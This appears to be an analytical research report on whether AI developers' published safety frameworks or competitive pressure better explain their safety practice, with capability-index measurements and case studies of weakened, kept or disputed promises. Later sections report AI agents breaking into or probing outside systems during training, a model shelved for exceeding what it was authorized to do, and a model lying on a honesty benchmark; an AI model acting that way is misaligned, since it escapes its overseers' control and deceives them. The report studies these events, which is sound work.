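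Even a policy's text can give two dates for when a promise changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes elements of Anthropic's original policy as continuing through version 2.2, until the company substantially rewrote it in February 2026. Zhu found that in October 2024 Anthropic had already replaced one general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Its more specific promise to pause training until its security was adequate lasted until February 2026. An analyst has to choose between these dates unless they code each clause of the pause pledge separately.

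The safest rule is to date a promise from the day its text became public and to record any announcement separately, since staff, investors and rivals may respond to the announcement first. Researchers should then match each model release with the framework in force when testing began and the one in force at release. Yearly data would be too coarse. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded thresholds for hacking ability in the company's draft framework, and the version published in August no longer contained them. Comparing Grok 4 only with xAI's framework at the end of 2025 would miss that it had exceeded the earlier thresholds.

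Developers also move promises between documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements, while keeping the original as the foundation of its approach. An analyst who codes only one of the two may record a promise as removed when it was only moved to the other. Automated alerts don't solve this problem, because most edits are trivial. For example, the tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged a July update to OpenAI's second framework that only replaced one article link with another.

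A promise may disappear because the developer has kept it. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from its list on 19 October. Coders should mark such a promise as fulfilled.

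Some developers, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, have no framework to score. Giving them a zero would place them just below Cohere, which scored 8 percent, and would ignore any promises they have made elsewhere. Excluding them would remove the developers that have promised least and much of the variation between developers. Both problems can be avoided by using one variable for whether a developer has a framework and another for how strong that framework is.

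### Nineteen revisions

Only seven of the twelve developers have published more than one labelled version. They have made 19 revisions: eight by Anthropic, four by xAI, three by Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. If xAI's two drafts of February 2025 don't count as promises, the total falls to 17. Observing developers more often would not help much, because a study that followed all twelve every month for three years would have 432 observations but still only 19 revisions. The five developers with a single version can serve as comparisons, but they cannot show what happens after a revision.

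The revisions also differ greatly in size. Anthropic materially changed or added 86 commitments in version 3.0 but only five in version 3.1, five weeks later. A variable that only marks each new version would count the two equally. Zhu's main count covers 12 of the 19 revisions, and Zhu coded version 3.1 as a separate check, so a researcher would still have to code the other six.

Ten of the 19 revisions were made between February and July 2026, so few later releases can show their effects. Counting a developer's first framework as a change would add twelve more, but seven of those were published in February 2025, so period constants would absorb whatever those seven had in common. Anthropic made eight of the 19 revisions, so any result should also be checked without it, which would leave eleven revisions by six developers.

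## Measuring competitive pressure

Developers publish dated safety frameworks, but nobody publishes a record of competitive pressure. Pressure depends on what a developer's managers expect to lose by waiting, so outsiders have to infer it. The table lists six indicators of pressure and the quantity each represents in the economic models of a race.

| Indicator | What it represents | How often outsiders can observe it | Main weakness |
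|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals near the frontier | Number of competitors | At each release | The count depends on the cut-off |
| Capability lead | Gap between leader and runner-up | At each release | Omits unreleased models; small gaps are mostly noise |
| Time since a rival's last major release | Sales lost by waiting longer | Daily | Developers may react before the release |
| Revenue share and growth | Size of the prize | Quarterly for listed companies, irregularly for others | Share and growth can move in opposite directions |
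| Dependence on new funding | Resources, and the cost of a delay | At each funding round | New money can relieve pressure or add to it |
| Statements by executives | Beliefs about rivals | Irregularly | Executives may gain by exaggerating |

### The lead in points and weeks

Capability lead is the measure with the best data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

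OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, scored 167. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, launched two days earlier, scored 165. Dividing the gap by the yearly rate converts it into time:

2 / 14 × 52 = 7.4 weeks.

OpenAI was therefore about seven weeks ahead, but its lead was gone by mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, according to Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. But OpenAI's model was three points behind on a competing index from Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra was still the latest frontier model in early December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

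The lead in weeks is less certain than the lead in points because the rate of improvement has varied. The record rose by 7 points in just over two months, a gain that would have taken six months at the earlier rate. Globaia also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025, on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that rate, a two-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress.

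An analyst can measure the lag without assuming a rate of progress by finding when the leading model first reached the follower's score. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026 with a score of 149.2. GPT-5 had passed that score eight and a half months earlier, whereas assuming a rate of 14 points a year gives a lag of almost eleven months. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The two calculations can differ even more. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026, but 8 points would be seven months at that rate.

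A developer can appear to lag because it is cautious. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, Anthropic's best model on the index trailed it by 5.8 points, or about 21 weeks. But Anthropic had built another model, Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release and which has no score in Epoch AI's September table. Transformer reports that tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggested GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, or slightly worse. An analyst who relied on the index might conclude that lagging makes developers cautious, when Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos had created part of the lag.

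### What an error of a point or two does

Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In another edition of Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 led again, by 162.5 to 161.7. The score of Meta's Muse Spark differed by two points between those two editions.

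An error of one point in each score could account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra (167) and Claude Fable 5.1 (165). If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and there is about an 8 percent chance that Claude Fable 5.1 was really the better model. If each error has a standard deviation of two points, the chance is 24 percent, and the seven-week lead has a standard error of more than ten weeks. Two points is more realistic, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The errors may partly cancel, though, because many of the same benchmarks determine both scores.

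These errors make pressure look like a weaker predictor than it is, because random error in a predictor shrinks its estimated effect. If true leads have a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2.8, a simple regression will on average recover only about 53 percent of the real effect. A study could therefore find that promises predict practice better than pressure does merely because it measured promises more accurately.

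Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what customers want. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those developers are further behind than their scores suggest.

### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

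These figures overstate how often the lead passes between developers. In Epoch AI's September table, eight of the 17 changes are OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models, and only nine passed the lead to another company. Between February 2024 and June 2026, developers held the lead for a median of about eleven weeks at a time, and OpenAI held it three times for six months or more. By November, Globaia had counted 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4.

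### Why lead and lag need separate variables

Ranking developers on a single scale from far behind to far ahead can hide the effect of competitive pressure. A developer with a narrow lead may fear being overtaken, and one close behind may see a chance to take the lead. A developer far behind may feel little pressure because it has few sales to lose, or a great deal because it needs an impressive release to attract investors.

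Suppose developers test for ten weeks when they lead by 8 points, and for four weeks when they lead by 1, trail by 1 or trail by 8. A straight line fitted to these four cases predicts that a developer leading by 1 will test for over three weeks longer than one trailing by 8, though both test for four weeks. If the developer trailing by 8 felt no pressure and also tested for ten weeks, the line would be flat, and the analyst would conclude that position doesn't matter.

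Analysts can solve this problem by defining two variables, lead and lag. Lead is a developer's best score minus its best rival's, or zero if the developer is behind. Lag is the best rival's score minus the developer's own, or zero if the developer is ahead. Analysts can then estimate a separate effect for each variable, and can divide lag into bands to allow the effect to differ between close and distant followers. The table shows lead and lag for nine developers, using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026, before it added Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

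| Developer | Best score | Lead | Lag | Other developers within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 0 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 0 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 0 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 0 | 6.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 0 | 7.3 | 4 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 0 | 7.3 | 4 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 0 | 20.0 | 1 |

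The number of rivals near the frontier depends heavily on the cut-off. Anthropic had one rival within 5 points, three within 5.5 and seven within 8. Analysts should choose the cut-off before looking at the data on practice, then check their results with other cut-offs. The last column gives the number of rivals near each developer, which was higher in the middle of the field than at the top.

### Releases, money and statements

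One measure of competitive pressure is the time since a rival's last major release, which outsiders can update daily once they decide which releases count. Zvi's *AI #192* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, with the highest score on Artificial Analysis' new index, but nobody outside the company could use it yet. An announcement may worry investors at once, but customers cannot switch until the model is available. Developers may also hear of a rival's launch in advance and hurry their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 5 February 2026, so neither company's pre-release testing can have been a response to the other's launch.

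Revenue shows how much a developer could lose, but it can grow while the developer's market share falls. If a company's sales double from $10 billion to $20 billion while the market triples from $20 billion to $60 billion, its share falls from 50 to 33 percent. Fast growth is also an ambiguous sign of pressure, since it may reassure managers or raise the cost of each week's delay. The relevant market also differs between companies. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) counts three major suppliers of models to businesses (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and treats Anthropic's position in coding tools for businesses as very different from its position among consumers, a difference that its share of all AI revenue would hide.

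Funding is easiest to observe when a company raises money, but the amount raised doesn't show whether competitive pressure has risen or fallen. Zvi reports that Anthropic obtained $63 billion in debt for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The loan lets Anthropic buy computing power without waiting for sales, but Anthropic must repay the lenders even if it pauses development. A better measure is how many months a developer could operate without new money. A company with $12 billion in cash that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns could operate for a year. Outsiders can seldom calculate this for private companies, but Anthropic's stock market listing, planned for 19 November 2026, should let them do so for Anthropic every quarter.

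Executives' statements come closest to measuring the expected loss itself, but executives choose when to make them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company offered to stop first. The condition may reflect real pressure, or it may only let companies appear to support restraint while avoiding it. Some companies have cited competitors when weakening their pause pledges. If researchers measure pressure by that explanation, pressure will seem to predict the weakening even if the company invented the explanation afterwards, so they should count only statements made before the decision. Zvi observes that what Anthropic tells investors in its listing documents differs from its other rhetoric, so researchers should code the two separately.

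### Pressure on everyone and pressure on one developer

Common pressure affects the whole industry at once. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services to retain customers. Faster progress also increases this pressure. A four-week delay sets a developer back about 1.1 points if the frontier moves at 14 points a year and 2.2 points if it moves at 29.

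Specific pressure affects one developer more than others. GPT-6 Astra's launch put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but it only widened Mistral's existing lag of about 20 points.

In panel data, period constants remove the effect of pressure that all developers share, just as they remove the effect of a pledge that every developer signs on the same day. If faster progress led all developers to cut two weeks of testing, the study would find no effect of pressure. The number of rivals near the frontier has the same problem, because it is nearly identical for all developers on a given date. A developer's lead or lag and the number of rivals near it retain some variation because they differ between developers.

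An analyst who leaves out period constants could estimate the effect of common pressure directly, but might confuse it with the effect of a new law or testing tool that arrived at the same time. The analyst could instead test whether common pressure affects some developers more than others. When investors become reluctant to fund AI, for example, a company with six months of cash should come under more pressure than Google, which can pay for AI from its other businesses.

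### Measuring the danger of the model itself

Stronger models need more safeguards, regardless of what rivals do. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer that tests for longer after taking the lead may do so because its lead gives it time or because its new model is more dangerous.

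The ECI alone cannot separate these explanations. On any date, a follower's lag is the leader's score minus its own, so the developer with the weakest model always has the largest lag. Adding a constant for each period removes the leader's score, and lag and capability then contain the same information about every follower.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index illustrate the difficulty. Across its nine companies, the correlation between a company's best ECI score by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the average of its Risk Assessment and Current Harms grades is 0.84, not far below the 0.93 for safety frameworks. This could be because developers that are behind cut corners, because developers take more care with stronger models, or because leading companies have more money for safety.

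A study needs a measure of dangerous capability that doesn't depend on rivals' scores, preferably from outside tests. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which was similarly capable. A difference in cyberattack capability can hardly explain the two decisions, but differences in safety commitments, competitive position or confidence in the safeguards could.

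## What developers did when a promise became costly

Since early 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each faced decisions in which keeping a safety promise would have meant losing time, customers or their place near the frontier. If promises determine what developers do, a developer should do what its promise says even when a rival is close behind. If competition matters more, it should slow down only when its lead is large enough, whatever it has promised. In several cases, something else, such as an accident or a government demand, may explain the decision better.

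| Date | Developer | Promise at stake | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Google | Publish a safety report on each major model | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before its report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Test models and meet set safeguards | Cut testing time, according to press reports, and added a competitor clause |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Add safeguards if a model might help make biological weapons | Narrowed the security standard, then added the safeguards |
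| February 2026 | OpenAI | Guard against misalignment in models with "High" hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex and disputed what the promise required |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped the pledge |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | None that clearly applied | Limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | At OpenAI, halt development at "Critical" capability until it has set a safeguards standard | Paused parts of their training |
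| September 2026 | OpenAI | Guard against misalignment | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

### Releasing first and reporting later

At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish a report, including safety tests, on each significant new model it released to the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a short account of the model and its tests, until 16 April. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), a Google executive said the company regarded the release as experimental and had already tested the model for safety, but the promise made no exception for experimental models released to the public.

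If Google had felt bound by its promise, it would have published the safety report on the day of release. Competition better explains why the model came out first, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in February and few customers would wait for a safety report. The delay shows that the public had to wait for the results, but it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026 over Google's framework, which requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher describes the episode in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of companies' safety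 policies. A Google spokesperson first told the group that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched models a week before the update, but this is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because launches were so frequent that almost any release would have closely followed a rival's.

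OpenAI also appeared to shorten its testing. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some staff and outside testers now had only days to examine models, compared with months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* linked these reports to the new framework that OpenAI published on 15 April, the day before it released its o3 model. OpenAI said it needed faster, automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

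OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to running these automated tests on every covered model before release. Slower examinations by experts, called deep dives, take place only if an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, requests them. The chapter on testing sets no minimum number of days, so OpenAI could cut testing from months to days without breaking the commitment. Automation may also have made a few days sufficient for some tests. The number of deep dives the group requested would be a better measure than testing time of whether OpenAI had become less careful.

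### What OpenAI's competitor clause allows

The same framework introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two danger thresholds) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

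That last condition requires little if the rival is careless. Suppose Aster, the invented developer, has promised eight weeks of testing, and Birch releases an equally dangerous model after one week. Aster could cut its testing to eight days, which would still be more careful than Birch, as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI announcing anything. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival raises that baseline, which could make weaker safeguards look acceptable even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. A study that counted only public announcements would miss this influence.

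If competition drives safety practice, we would expect developers to add such clauses as the field becomes more crowded, and OpenAI did cite the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as a reason to share its thinking. But a developer making a sincere conditional promise would write much the same clause. The clause is evidence that OpenAI changed its promises, but to show that it changed its practice, we would need a release for which it used weaker safeguards because of a rival.

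### Disputes over what a promise required

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before such models are used internally at large scale. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that the company's safeguards might not appear to meet this requirement. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also carry out long harmful operations without human direction. It conceded that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

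The text gives OpenAI only a little support. The list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it does, as something that could make a skilled hacking model more dangerous. A developer that wanted to keep the promise regardless of the consequences would probably have followed the list.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached one of the burdensome thresholds discussed earlier, but it read the requirement narrowly, which reduced what it had to do. Researchers who record only whether a developer declares a threshold reached would therefore overestimate how much the declaration changed its practice.

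xAI's breach involved less interpretation. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a loss of control may be more likely when a model acts on its own, as coding models do. Competition could hardly have intensified much in a week, so the release doesn't look like a sincere promise giving way to new pressure. Decoupling or careless drafting is more likely. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit. xAI may have worked to meet the limit by then, or the result may have been luck.

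### A promise that Anthropic kept

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its new model, Claude Opus 4, posed little risk of helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and the company applied them.

Holden Karnofsky helped devise AI developers' safety policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes engineers building filters into Anthropic's products, customers complaining when the filters blocked harmless requests, and other companies that sell access to Claude having to run the same filters. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models' safeguards so hard to bypass.

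Wang and colleagues recommended this kind of disclosure. Karnofsky has an interest in showing that a policy he helped invent had an effect, but he also doubts whether the result was worth the effort, which makes him more credible. His account is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a promise improved practice.

Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep. On 14 May, eight days before it released the model, it narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argues in its list of changes that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. Karnofsky's more practical explanation is that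 protecting the model from sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic met its security standard in late May would miss that the company had just lowered it.

### A promise that Anthropic dropped

The old policy also committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. People generally took this to require protecting models from state-backed hackers at the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge.

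Anthropic's pledge to pause had always included an exception based on what its rivals did. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the pledge and used the exception later. Karnofsky argued against this because he expected that using the exception would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could abandon such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

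Anthropic's explanations put different weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, stressed it most, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to both Futurism and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers would set the pace if only the careful ones paused. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up.

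Anthropic (2026) gives two other reasons. First, tests could not settle whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A larger laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, American politics had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on a government to make its rivals take the same precautions.

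Karnofsky emphasizes flaws in the policy's design. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because any other finding would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account matches the earlier prediction that a developer's reading of its own tests will be biased when a bad result would require a very damaging response. Competition still contributes to this pressure, since a pause is so damaging largely because rivals would keep going.

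His account and the events of May 2025 together fit the binding theory of promises better than either does alone. Anthropic kept its promise when the required safeguards were, in its own words, feasible at "reasonable costs", and dropped it when keeping it looked likely to require a pause of perhaps years. A binding promise should hold until the burden of keeping it passes some limit. However, two decisions by one company can't establish such a limit, and Anthropic's views about what makes AI safe may also have changed between the two decisions.

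### What critics said, and other possible causes

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust, since the company abandoned many previous commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. GovAI thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the risk. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but warned of "frog-boiling", in which small rationalizations lead to a dangerous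 place.

Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. A correct forecast is better evidence for the competition account than an explanation offered afterwards, though Hermle and Leicht didn't say when or at what cost this would happen.

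GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026, and by Zhu's count each strengthened slightly more existing commitments than it weakened. This is some evidence that Anthropic's revision did not immediately lead others to weaken theirs, but in the summer xAI and Naver weakened more commitments than they strengthened.

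Pressure from the US government is another possible cause. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department at the time because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Engadget described the policy change in a headline as coming "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". The dispute may have affected when Anthropic published the revision, but it probably did not prompt it, since Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025.

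Anthropic refused to allow those two uses. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Within about a week, Anthropic had dropped one promise and lost a major customer over another restriction. It faced the same rivals in both cases, so its competitive position alone can't explain the difference, but how much it stood to lose may. A long pause could have ended Anthropic's place at the frontier, whereas refusing the military lost it one customer and may have attracted others, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

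Legal exposure is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had left the pledge out of that document, so the law gave it little reason to drop the pledge. OpenAI made a similar split with its second framework. Laws that make companies follow their published frameworks may therefore encourage them to put their more ambitious promises elsewhere.

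### What remains of Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it is ahead applies only to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one rival is careless, the situation that worries the company most.

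The second commitment will also be hard to check. Karnofsky points out that a company can seldom know the state of its rivals' safeguards, or even what their internal models can do. He expects both the benefits and the harms of these clauses to be small. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the latest version still had an appendix on competitors.

### Holding back despite rivals

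Two months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic was giving only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's strong ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Anthropic's promises did not clearly require this restraint. GovAI notes that version 3.0 had removed references to cyber operations, and the commitment to delay when in the lead applies only to models with far broader abilities. Competition does not easily explain the restraint either, since holding back Mythos left Anthropic behind OpenAI on the public index. The model's danger is a better explanation, perhaps together with fear of being blamed for an attack. The restriction may also have hurt Anthropic's business less than it seems, because Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organizations and the publicity may have helped it sell security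 services.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in August and September 2026 after AI agents broke into or probed outside systems during testing and training. OpenAI paused training aimed at upcoming releases for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI also paused most other training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

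OpenAI's framework contains a promise directly relevant to its August pause. The company must halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. The commitment account therefore predicts a halt at about the time OpenAI paused. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were adequate, and it began releasing Astra only two days after confirming the classification.

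The incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than promises or competition do. Anthropic paused in the same period even though it no longer had a pause pledge, and neither company had a comfortable lead. In the race models, developers can stop together, but a shared shock would produce the same pattern without coordination. A study with data on promises and rivals but not on incidents could easily attribute the pauses to the wrong cause.

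The pauses also set development back fairly little. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, compared with OpenAI's two-point lead in early September. The true loss was probably smaller because the August pause covered only part of the company's training. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The August pause is consistent with his prediction, since a two-week pause after an accident is quite different from an open-ended one required by a promise.

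OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The framework calls for evidence that a dangerous model follows instructions or that people can stop it when it doesn't, so the decision fits the commitment account. It would also make sense for a company with no safety promises, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Since the fault would harm customers too, the commercial and safety reasons for holding the model back are hard to separate.

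The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November. Anthropic may lose more from the training delay of at least six weeks that it disclosed later that month. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and at the faster rate METR estimated for Anthropic's models, it is about 3.3. Anthropic's delay could therefore set it back by as much as the gap between the top two developers in September. It is the clearest recent example of a developer accepting a competitive loss after weakening its promise to pause, although Amodei announced it in an essay arguing for laws that would bind his rivals too.

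### Cases that never become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their promises, because people notice some decisions more than others. Journalists have little reason to report that a developer tested a model for the promised eight weeks and released it on schedule. Most reports of shortened testing depend on someone inside the company talking. The Midas Project looks for violations and changes, so even an accurate list from it would include few kept promises.

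Selective reporting can also make competition seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose developers made 100 promises that became costly, 50 with a close rival and 50 without, and broke 10 in each group, so competition had no effect. Suppose also that journalists reported 60 percent of the breaches that involved a close rival, because these fit a story about a race, but only 20 percent of other breaches and 5 percent of kept promises.

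| | Broken, actual | Kept, actual | Broken, reported | Kept, reported | Share broken among reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 10 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| No close rival | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Developers break a fifth of their costly promises, whether or not a rival is close. A reader of the news would conclude that they break most of them, and do so much more often when a rival is close.

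Companies create the opposite bias when they publicize their own restraint. Much of what outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has the same reason to announce a pause it considered and rejected.

Developers' least visible shortcut may be to interpret a borderline test result in their own favour, which breaks no promise. Karnofsky's description of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments is valuable because insiders seldom discuss such pressure publicly, but it doesn't show how often the pressure changed a result at Anthropic or elsewhere.

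Quiet changes to the promises themselves are only slightly easier to find. Anthropic recorded its narrower security standard of May 2025 in a list of changes, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* drew attention to the company's revisions that month, but few policies are read that closely. Developers without a framework, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have no framework promises to break, so a list of broken promises may make them look more reliable than companies that made promises and fell short.

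Researchers can reduce these biases by starting with a complete list of model releases instead of a list of controversies. For each release, they can record which promises applied, how close test results came to a threshold and what the developer did, including the many cases where nothing newsworthy happened. They should also ask developers and outside testers about delayed or cancelled releases, since a list of finished releases would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra.

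## What studies of other industries found

AI developers have faced only a handful of costly decisions in public, but researchers in other fields have compared thousands of factories, inspection stations and scientific projects, most of which never made the news. They found that some promises changed nothing, while others may have prevented accidents. They also found that competition made some organizations careless and others safer.

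### A promise that nobody checked

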